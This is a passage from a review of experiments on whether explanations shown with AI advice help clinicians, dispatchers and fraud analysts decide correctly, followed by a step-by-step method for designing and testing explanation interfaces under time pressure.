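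The three groups with AI together covered 3.7 percentage points more than the group without it. The two groups with the framework covered 2.4 points more than the chatbot group. People who built up the analysis themselves did not clearly cover more than those who received it complete (p = 0.06), but they asked for a wider range of analysis and reported slightly less effort (6.2 out of 7, compared with 6.6). The lower effort is a little surprising, since the complete version was meant to save work. Absorbing someone else's analysis may be more tiring than developing one in small pieces.

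These gains are small, and more than half of the people who started the study are missing from the results. Completion rates also differed between the groups, which could have biased the comparison. Few participants were likely to be professional negotiators, who may gain less from seeing the framework if they already know it well.

The framework did not help people identify more of the risks in their own proposals, and few asked the AI to check or challenge its analysis. Ma and colleagues found that people improved mostly in the areas the framework covered. The pilots given recommendations had a similar difficulty with Hanover, where the table had no column for the traffic they needed to consider.

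## Whether explanations improve decisions once they are used

An explanation can sit in the right place on the screen, take two seconds to read and still make decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right in a share p of cases. When it is right, people who read the explanation decide correctly more often than people who see only the advice, by g percentage points. When it is wrong, they decide correctly less often, by h points. If staff read the explanation in a share u of cases, accuracy changes on average by

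u × [p·g − (1 − p)·h]

Wider use of an explanation increases its effect, whether helpful or harmful. A misleading explanation that nurses take in at a glance will spread errors faster than one they never open. An explanation can also improve outcomes on average while worsening them for patients for whom the AI is wrong. Experiments therefore need to compare AI advice with and without explanations, and to report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. Most of the experiments that do this involve medical images.

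### Persuasion works in both directions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. (The final paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.) Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI got ten of them right. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some groups also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the AI's diagnosis, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an early language model that could read images. People were right 69.7% of the time on their own and 75.8% with the AI.

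| Shown with the diagnosis | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with showing only the AI's confidence, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. For an AI that is right ten times in twelve, the net gain is 2.9 points. That gain would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%, assuming people still reacted the same way. The evidence is also stronger for the harm than for the benefit. The extra loss when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but a direct comparison of overall accuracy found no significant difference between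 the four displays.

GPT-4V seldom invented features; it more often exaggerated ambiguous ones in the photograph. When the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the text described the mole's two halves as mismatched, which was arguably true. But a layperson cannot tell how much asymmetry is suspicious.

Explanations can mislead even people with medical training. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images with an AI that was right 70% of the time, 20 each with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, and both. Average accuracy over all cases did not differ between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants scored 6.2 points lower with written explanations than with heat maps, and 7.3 points lower than with both. They still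 ranked written explanations highest. They also guessed that the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with written explanations, although it was equally accurate in all four conditions.

An explanation that is quick to read may speed up agreement more than scrutiny. In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right on six. The study compared local explanations, which concern the case at hand, with global explanations, which concern how the tool works in general. The local explanations were boxes drawn around the suspicious areas, and the global ones were typical images of the disease for comparison.

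| | Boxes on the X-ray (local) | Typical image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on the advice, AI right | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on the advice, AI wrong | 19.6 | 23.5 |

The difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance, since each physician saw only two such cases. But the physicians moved towards the AI's answer faster with boxes, whether or not it was right. Every participant received some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind is better than advice alone.

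### How far expertise protects

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task. The physicians named up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, out of hundreds of skin diseases, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, their first answer was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with written explanations (17.7 points), but a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Zewe's report in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with only a prediction is therefore true of the averages but may not reflect a real difference.

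Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. Part of the reason must be that the physicians started at only 11.5% accuracy and had little to lose, whereas the laypeople started near 70%. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence of resilience, because the students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

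The timing of the AI's answer mattered even for the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential rose by 19 points when the AI's answer came first. But written explanations also made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable even without a gain in accuracy, because a physician who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask a colleague.

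Optometrists were not resilient. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 87 of them how soon patients should see a specialist in glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that can destroy sight without early symptoms. They could choose within three months, in three to twelve months, or not at present. An answer counted as correct if it matched when the patient had needed surgery. The optometrists judged five cases alone and then five with each of three kinds of AI support. The first showed only the recommendation. The second added the three most important inputs according to SHAP, without their scores. The third used a simpler model and showed its full calculation on a scorecard. A patient starts with 470 points, loses some for each worrying test result, and needs an urgent referral if the total falls below 395.

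The detailed figures come from an earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

| | Alone | Recommendation only | With top three inputs | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Median seconds per case | 35 | 28 | 33 | 33 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 77% | 92% | 85% |

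The AI alone was right on 80% of these cases. Accuracy did not differ reliably among the three kinds of support. The recommendation alone saved seven seconds, but adding either explanation reduced the saving to two. Optometrists were significantly more likely to follow wrong advice when they saw the top three inputs than when they saw only the recommendation, although each person received wrong advice only once with each kind of support. Practice may also explain part of the gain over working alone, because everyone did the unaided cases first.

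These averages imply that the optometrists followed correct advice only about 71% to 78% of the time, so in every arrangement they followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice. A likely reason is that the AI's mistakes resembled their own. Three of the four cases it got wrong were false alarms, and optometrists working alone overrated the urgency in about half of the cases where that was possible. If the same test results lead both the optometrist and the model to overrate the urgency, showing the optometrist a list of those results will only confirm the error.

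Only 2.3% of the optometrists preferred the recommendation without an explanation, although it was the fastest option and misled the fewest of them. More than half preferred the scorecard. A hospital that chose between these displays by asking its staff would probably choose one with an explanation, without evidence that the extra time improves referrals.

### Whether an explanation can expose a faulty model

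Regulators and developers often hope that explanations will work as a safety check, so that a clinician who sees a model relying on the wrong thing will discount its advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at the X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The researchers randomly assigned them to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. Some predictions came from a normal model and others from one with a deliberate, systematic bias. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

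| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy clinicians lost when using the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Although this made the model's fault visible, clinicians may not have known how to interpret a highlighted bone, or may have assumed that the model had found something they had missed.

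Kayser and colleagues help to explain why this kind of check is unreliable. They had three radiologists rate each explanation's factual accuracy separately from whether the AI's diagnosis was right. One can be right when the other is wrong, because a model can describe real shadows on a lung and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

| | Explanation mostly accurate | Explanation mostly inaccurate |
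|---|---|---|
| AI right | Convincing, and the doctor accepts good advice | Confusing, and the doctor may reject good advice |
| AI wrong | Misleading, and the doctor may accept bad advice | Revealing, and the doctor may catch the error |

In the convincing and revealing cases, doctors who saw both text and a heat map scored 6.3 points higher than doctors without explanations. In the confusing and misleading cases, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Text was especially risky in the misleading cases, where doctors agreed with the AI about 10% more often with text than without an explanation.

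A developer cannot show only the helpful explanations, because picking them out requires knowing whether the AI is right, and anyone who knew that would not need an explanation. A more realistic aim is a method whose explanations are visibly worse when the model is wrong. Heat maps seem to have done this a little and fluent text rather less, since a language model writes equally smooth sentences whether it is right or wrong.

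### Experiments with better results

Explanations have sometimes raised accuracy. *Dermatologist like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* reports that dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases with and without melanoma, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an explaining system than with a standard one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports an improvement, but all the AI advice in that study was correct. Such a design can only measure how explanations affect decisions when the advice is right. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would also raise accuracy under those conditions.

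The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a more typical outcome. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The predictions improved accuracy significantly, but adding heat maps brought no significant further gain.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display meant to let doctors check an AI's diagnosis, using 69 physicians. The display showed the diagnosis next to four X-rays that physicians had confirmed as examples of that disease, and left the doctor to compare them with the patient's X-ray. When the AI was right, accuracy was 69% with this display, 65% with a heat map, 64% with the diagnosis alone and 45% without AI. When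 the AI was wrong, accuracy was between 24% and 27% in all four conditions.

The retrieved images may have helped people accept good advice, though the differences between the displays are well within the margin of error. They didn't visibly help people reject bad advice. This is disappointing for the idea of checkable explanations, but matching an X-ray against four examples is a much weaker check than following a line through a maze, because if the AI has mistaken one disease for a similar-looking one, the examples will resemble the X-ray too.

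### The missing clock

None of these experiments is good evidence about decisions that must be made in seconds. Gomez and colleagues and Kayser and colleagues describe no time limit, and Xu and colleagues mention none in describing their design. The abstract of Jabbour and colleagues' paper gives neither a time limit nor decision times. The researchers who tested boxes and typical images acknowledged that their website lacked the time pressure of real practice.

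Where researchers measured time, explanations slowed people down. Kayser and colleagues' participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. The extra seven seconds is trivial for a doctor working through a list of routine scans, but it would be a large share of the time available to a controller with an urgent conflict, or to a dispatcher whose caller is describing someone who has collapsed.

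A deadline could change the results in either direction. People might skip the explanation, which would reduce both its harm and its benefit. Or they might absorb the conclusion without checking it, as the rise in overreliance among hurried puzzle-solvers suggests. The second seems more likely for short text and boxes, which people can take in without meaning to.

### A fast model that dispatchers did not follow

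Real emergency calls have the time pressure that the experiments lack. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from the caller's description and start giving instructions for chest compressions. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests go unrecognised during the first call.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. A model analysed calls and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either displayed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or recorded the alert without displaying it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were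 instructed to send an ambulance and a physician's vehicle at once. The paper does not mention any reasons being displayed with the alerts, so the trial is evidence about advice without explanations.

| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert displayed (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
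| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. In the group with alerts, the model alerted dispatchers about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest, and they would have caught another 22 arrests if they had heeded every alert. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, suggest that further training might help, and cite other research in which staff hesitated to act on decision support.

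The dispatchers had some reason to hesitate. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to the alert group, 2,122 (82%) turned out not to be cardiac arrests. The researchers left these false alarms out of the main comparison, but dispatchers had still received between four and five of them for every real arrest. When dispatchers suspected an arrest themselves, they were right 56% of the time. The model was accurate in that it missed few arrests, but any one of its alerts was less likely to be right than a dispatcher's own suspicion.

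Dispatchers in the trial also had little room to improve. The trial compared only calls on which the model had raised an alarm, and dispatchers who were not shown the alert still recognised 90.5% of those arrests. The researchers had chosen the trial's size to detect a 10-point improvement, which would have required a recognition rate above 100%. A real improvement of two or three points could have gone undetected.

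Nobody in Copenhagen tested whether an explanation would have helped. Showing a few of the caller's words beside the alert, such as "making a snoring noise", might have let a dispatcher check in a second or two whether the model had picked up the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest. It might equally have made false alarms more convincing.

A service could also send a full response to every alert, which requires no explanation. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that this would have caught 54 arrests that dispatchers missed, but would have required 1,519 additional ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest caught. A service could decide in advance, without time pressure, whether that trade-off is acceptable. The dispatcher would still need to talk the caller through compressions until the ambulance arrives.

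### The argument for validation instead

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals should stop expecting explanations to justify individual predictions. Ghassemi is also one of the authors of the later dermatology study. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

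1. A clinician looks at an explanation to decide whether to believe this particular output.
2. Current methods only approximate what the model did, and they leave a gap for the reader to fill. A heat map over the lower right lung tells the doctor where the model found something, but it does not tell her whether the model responded to fluid, to a rib or to the edge of the image.
3. People tend to fill the gap with whatever they would have looked for themselves, so the explanation reassures them without giving evidence that the output is correct.
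4. Careful testing on many patients, including patients from other hospitals, measures correctness directly.
5. Hospitals should therefore rely on validation, and regulators should not make case-level explanations a condition of use. Developers and auditors can still use explanation methods to look for faults in a model.

In the invented example, the surgical patient's nurse could be told either that lactate added 13 points to the patient's risk of sepsis, or that one in eight alerts after bowel surgery on this ward over the past year turned out to be sepsis. The second statement is much more useful for deciding how quickly to fetch a doctor, even though it doesn't explain how the model works.

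The results from Jabbour and colleagues' biased models fit the argument well. Clinicians looking at one patient at a time did not recover from the bias, even with the evidence on the screen. A tester who compared the model's accuracy in patients over and under 80 could have found an age-related fault before any clinician saw it. TREWS users, who came to trust the system mainly by seeing it work, also fit the argument.

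Validating a model, however, establishes only how good its advice is, and a hospital also has to find out what its own staff do with that advice. The Copenhagen model detected 84.1% of arrests in old recordings and 85.0% in live calls, but staff did not clearly get better at recognizing arrests. The glaucoma AI was right on 80% of the study's cases, while the optometrists who used it were right on about 60%. If validation is to replace explanation, it has to cover the people and the model working together.

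### The best replies

The strongest reason to want an explanation is that a model's average accuracy in validation may not apply to a particular patient. Lactate rises after a seizure as well as in sepsis. If the model has no information about a patient's seizure, a nurse who knows about it can discount the sepsis alert when she sees "lactate" beside it. Statistics about past patients would not let her do that. Xu and colleagues found that people outperformed the AI mainly when a skin disease had atypical symptoms or the photograph contained something unexpected, so experts do have something to contribute on unusual cases.

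There is no evidence yet that explanations help clinicians contribute their own knowledge. When the AI was wrong, the physicians in Solomon and colleagues' study did no better with a heat map or example images than with the diagnosis alone, and the optometrists did worse. In some unusual cases, the software could also warn that the patient differs from those in the validation study or that an important value is missing. Such a warning doesn't explain the prediction, and it takes a second to read. But the software has to detect what is unusual, and it cannot warn about a seizure it has no record of. In cases like that, a short list of inputs is still useful in a way that validation cannot replace.

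Accountability is another reason to keep explanations. A doctor who acts on an alert may have to justify the decision to a patient, a colleague or a court, and the system's past accuracy is a weak justification. The air traffic controllers whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations most of all for reports and supervisors. Accountability is a good reason to store explanations for later, but it only weakly supports displaying them during the decision.

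Defenders of explanations can also argue that experts learn from them. Over weeks, a clinician might discover which inputs cause the model to make errors and then spot a bad alert without reading the explanation. Almost none of the evidence against explanations is relevant to this argument, because the experiments lasted one session and usually didn't let people find out how their patients fared. Alami found that training with explanations reduced blind reliance, which gives the idea some support. However, people who learn from a plausible but wrong explanation may repeat the mistake when they work without AI.

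In 2026, Ghassemi told Zewe that both AI and explanation methods can trigger automation bias, in which users defer to the system, and that AI should fill in gaps where users miss subtle signs. Zewe describes one way to do this, a form of cognitive forcing in which clinicians commit to a hypothesis before the AI suggests other conditions to consider.

### Which side the evidence favours when time is short

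For decisions that experts must make in seconds, the evidence favours validation over explanation. In studies that compared them with plain advice, explanations added about four to seven seconds and seldom improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. In Copenhagen, the model was only about 20 seconds ahead of the dispatchers, so seven seconds of reading would have used up about a third of its lead. Experts working under that time pressure need to know beforehand how often the alert is right and what to do when it appears.

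The experiments show that common explanations, such as heat maps, lists of inputs and written rationales, are poor at revealing errors. They don't show that clinicians rely on a model more wisely when they know its track record, because none of the main experiments compared track records with explanations. A track record could also cause overreliance, because staff who know that a system is right 95% of the time may stop looking for its errors.

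When experts have a few minutes, the interface can give a reason that they can check against something already in view, such as the words a caller has just used or the projected positions of two aircraft. The evidence for this approach comes from experiments with mazes and from controllers' preferences, so developers should treat it as a promising guess. They should be most cautious with written rationales in this setting. These were the most popular explanations among the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study and the most persuasive to the laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study, but in both studies they did the most damage when the AI was wrong.

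When a doctor has an hour or more to decide, as with many sepsis alerts, the time it takes to read an explanation is a minor drawback, and the reply about unusual cases is stronger. She can examine the patient and form an opinion before looking at what the model relied on. If the two conflict, she has time to find out why.

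## Designing and testing an explanation interface for a given workflow

A hospital or control centre that wants to add an explanation to an alert has to find out what its staff could use in the time they have, and then whether using it improves their decisions. The early steps below require few resources and can show that the later ones aren't worth taking.

| Step | What the team should have at the end |
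|---|---|
| 1. Observe the work | The time budget, measured on real shifts |
| 2. List the experts' questions | What staff ask at each step, in their own words |
| 3. Choose an explanation | The shortest one that answers the commonest questions, with detail on demand |
| 4. Place it | A mock-up inside the display that staff already watch |
| 5. Run the model silently | Evidence that the data arrive on time and the explanations vary with the case |
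| 6. Simulate | Decisions by practitioners under the measured time limit |
| 7. Roll out in stages | A live comparison on one unit, with a way to switch back |
| 8. Keep measuring | A date and a rule for keeping, shortening or removing the explanation |

### From a stopwatch to a mock-up

Observers should measure how long the expert has between an alert and the moment they must decide or turn to something else. They should do this during both busy and quiet shifts, because an explanation short enough for the average alert will be too long for many others. They should also time what the expert already does in that period, such as finding the patient and recording a response, because only the remaining time is available for the explanation.

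The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European project on plants such as pulp mills and power stations, recommends turning users' needs into questions they might ask about the model. On a dashboard for a mining process, for example, a band around the forecast answers "How certain is the model prediction?" and a set of plots answers "What are the current sensor trends?" Operators found the sensor plots more useful than a list of the available models. If nurses mostly need to know who is free to see the patient, explaining the model's output won't help them.

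In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung and colleagues (2026) designed an explanation interface for a system that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. They showed future users rough sketches of 17 kinds of explanation and kept the five that users preferred. The first level of the interface, beside the recommendation, shows how certain the system is and warns if an input value is highly unusual. A button opens the second level, which shows the available inputs, the influence of each one, and simplified if-then rules that approximate the calculation.

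Four physicians and four nurses then judged the mock-ups in separate groups, so that the physicians would not sway the nurses. Both groups liked the first level. The physicians chose the fullest version of the second level's input list, with values and times, and the nurses chose the shortest. The nurses read the chart of each input's influence correctly but doubted that nursing staff would use it. One physician asked about the chart, "Which consequences should be drawn?" The physicians wanted the if-then rules removed because they thought the rules would give a false sense of understanding the model.

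Jung and colleagues conclude that designers should not put anything important only on the second level, since nurses probably won't open it. When no input is unusual, physicians wanted the interface to show the words "No Input Warning", while nurses wanted an empty space. The empty space is quicker to scan, but users could mistake it for a check that failed to run.

The study was small, and the physicians had helped to develop the system. Nobody used real patient data, made a decision or worked against a clock. The results can guide the next mock-up, but they are not evidence that the explanations improve ventilation. The hospital plans to put the system on a separate tablet beside the ventilator's monitor. Staff will have to look away from the monitor to read the tablet, so the short first level will become more important.

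### Predicting reading time from the layout

Practitioners have little time to test mock-ups, so a designer might want to estimate how long each layout will take to use. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, built a model that does this for digital nuclear control rooms. Students and experienced operators followed printed procedures in a simulated control room, finding and checking values on a screen with a mouse. If N is the number of elements on the screen, q is the share of pairs with confusingly similar names, and D is the distance the cursor travels in pixels, the predicted time in seconds is

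T = k₁·N·(1 + q) + a + b·log₂(D/50 + 1) + k₂·q + k₃·N·q

The first term covers visual search, and the next two cover moving the mouse. The fourth covers deciding between similar names, and the last covers the extra delay when a crowded screen also has similar names. The researchers fitted the constants separately for students and operators and for three types of task. They used 70% of 548 trials for fitting and tested the result on the rest.

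On the test data, the predictions for each step were off by 3.17 seconds on average, with a correlation of 0.664 between predicted and observed times. That accuracy could help a designer reject a layout that takes 20 seconds longer than another, but it is too rough for choosing between explanations that take four and six seconds. Students took 25.3 seconds on average for one step that was predicted to take 15.7, and predictions for 14 of the 69 step averages were off by more than five seconds. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people were hesitating, searching again or checking their work, which the formula leaves out.

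Designers should be even more careful with the individual terms. For operators on hard tasks, the fitted b is 2.553, so the formula predicts that moving the cursor 800 pixels would add more than ten seconds. A person can usually move a mouse that far in a second or two. The distance term probably includes time operators spent reading and checking, so moving a button closer would save much less time than predicted. The model also does not account for time pressure, and the tasks included no AI advice or explanations. For an explanation interface, the model is useful at best for discarding poor layouts before practitioners see them.

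### The silent run

In a silent run, the software processes live cases and logs its outputs, but nobody sees or acts on them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what its proposed silent evaluation should check, including missing data, delays, and whether predicted risks match patients' outcomes. A British project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used its silent run to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

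The team should also log each explanation exactly as staff would have seen it. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared three feature attribution methods on the same card-fraud model. LIME named the same input in 89.7% of its explanations. Staff would soon stop reading a line that hardly ever changed, and a silent run can reveal this repetition before staff see the explanations. The methods also disagreed. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of the inputs they listed for a typical transaction.

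A review of silent trials in medicine found wide variation in how researchers run them and no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A hospital therefore has to set its own pass mark, preferably before it sees the results.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations opened | Log clicks, or use eye-tracking in simulation if the explanation is always visible | People may open a panel without reading it |
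| Reading time | Time the open panel or the gaze on it | A long look can mean interest or confusion |
| Time to decision | Time from the alert to the expert's decision | Busy staff may act first and record later |
| Acceptance of advice | Count it separately for right and wrong advice | A single combined rate hides overreliance |
| Workload | Give the NASA-TLX questionnaire straight after the task | People who stop checking also report less effort |
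| Use after months | Log voluntary use at, say, three, six and twelve months | Compulsory clicks look like use |

Acceptance is the hardest to measure well. In live work, somebody has to judge later whether each piece of advice was right, ideally without knowing which display the expert saw. In simulation the right answer is known, but errors may be too rare to study. If the AI is wrong one time in ten and 20 clinicians handle ten cases each, only 20 decisions involve wrong advice. Even if clinicians follow half of it, the true rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 72%. Planting more errors gives more data but makes participants more suspicious than they would be at work. Recruiting more people or adding more cases is better, though it costs more.

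Zhu and colleagues used NASA-TLX, a workload index with six scales, to test AICare. Its performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating is bad on all six scales. In the original version, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988, people also see the scales in 15 pairs and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times they pick it.

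Suppose a nurse rates mental demand at 70, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 80, performance at 30, effort at 60 and frustration at 50. The plain average, which many researchers use, is 50. If she picked the scales 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1 times, in the same order, the weighted score is (4×70 + 0×10 + 5×80 + 2×30 + 3×60 + 1×50) ÷ 15, or about 65. The plain average is lower because it gives physical demand, which hardly matters for reading an alert, as much weight as time pressure. For time-critical work, researchers should report the time pressure and mental demand ratings alongside the total.

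Satisfaction questionnaires are useful for finding confusing labels, but they can't replace these measures. The EXPLAIN Project also warns that operators often don't separate an explanation's quality from the AI's performance, so they may rate an explanation highly because the model performs well.

### Why the trial needs AI without an explanation

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise a 2018 test in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with the system's predictions and explanations than on their own, but the test had no "arm", or comparison condition, in which they saw only the predictions, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

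Two experiments on fraud detection included that arm. Both used the same three professional analysts and real purchases from an online shop, chosen from those that were hardest for the shop's model to classify. In the first, Jesus and colleagues selected transactions so that half were fraudulent. Analysts were right 62.0% of the time with the transaction data alone, 51.0% when they also saw the model's risk score, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when they saw an explanation as well. The score appeared to reduce accuracy, and explanations appeared to recover some of the loss, although the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

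Amarasinghe and colleagues then made the task more like the real job. They used the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, and increased the transactions to 500 per arm. They also added two placebo arms, in which the "explanation" listed random inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

Accuracy was no longer a good measure at the real fraud rate, because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time. The researchers measured lost revenue instead. After consulting the analysts, they assumed that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, and that declining a genuine purchase costs 0.8 times its value. The share of revenue lost is then

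(3 × value of missed frauds + 0.8 × value of genuine purchases declined) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine purchases)

The 4 stands for the purchase itself plus the customer's expected future spending.

| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per transaction | Accuracy | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 3.2% |
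| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 1.6% |

Analysts using the SHAP version were 12 seconds faster and about five percentage points more accurate than with data alone, but 16 seconds slower and no more accurate than with the score alone. None of the three methods significantly changed the revenue lost, and the placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Analysts still felt surer of their decisions with real explanations and recognised that the placebos were poor.

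In the more realistic experiment, showing the model's score raised accuracy instead of lowering it. The finding about explanations changed less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that Jesus and colleagues had attributed a statistically significant gain to explanations, but the earlier paper reported no significant gain over the score alone. The second experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell whether the fraud rate, the escalation button or something else caused the different results.

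The times also need careful interpretation because they include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated case. Without the penalty, analysts took roughly 44 seconds with data alone and 38 with the score, so most of the score's apparent time saving came from fewer escalations. The three real explanations still added about 4 to 11 seconds. The arms also ran one after another, and the placebos came late, when analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Analysts received no feedback on their performance. A hospital with more than three participants should vary the order of the arms.

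### Simulation and staged roll-out

A simulation should reproduce the time pressure, interruptions and share of false alarms found in the real work. One fraud analyst said the experiment was much less stressful than real work because there were fewer transactions to review. At least some of the analysts seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would at work. Testing in calmer conditions can therefore lead designers to overestimate how long people will spend reading explanations and how much they will notice.

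The next step is a small live study in which the advice affects real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting these studies, which fall between the silent run and a large comparative trial. Its development involved 151 experts from 18 countries, who rated possible items in two rounds. A group of 16 then voted on the final list, and each item needed 80% agreement. The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones.

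Under the DECIDE-AI checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, researchers should describe the intended users and how the system will fit into the care pathway. Other items cover how users get to know the system, its usability and its possible harms, according to The Publication Plan's *DECIDE-AI* (2022). Other hospitals need these details to judge whether a result would apply to them. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and doesn't prescribe a study design, so a study could follow it without including an arm with AI but no explanations. The experts also dropped two items on health economics, which they considered a separate matter, so a hospital would have to measure the staff time itself.

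If the small study goes well, the hospital can extend the system ward by ward and keep the old procedure available in case the system fails. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation whenever the model or the interface changes. This makes sense for explanations, because even rewording a line can change how often people accept the advice. Hospitals have few examples to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

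### A deterioration alert with 30 seconds

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model flags a ward patient as at risk of deteriorating within hours. The alert goes to a nurse who covers several wards at night. The nurse must decide whether to visit the patient at once or ask the ward staff to repeat the measurements.

Observers time 50 alerts from the hospital's old system. In three-quarters of them, the nurse has at least 30 seconds before the next call or task, so the team allows 30 seconds per alert. Finding the record and looking at the trend takes 18 seconds, and recording the decision takes 5, which leaves 7 seconds for an explanation. Nurses most often ask "What has changed?", followed by "Is that reading current?", and hardly any ask how the model works.

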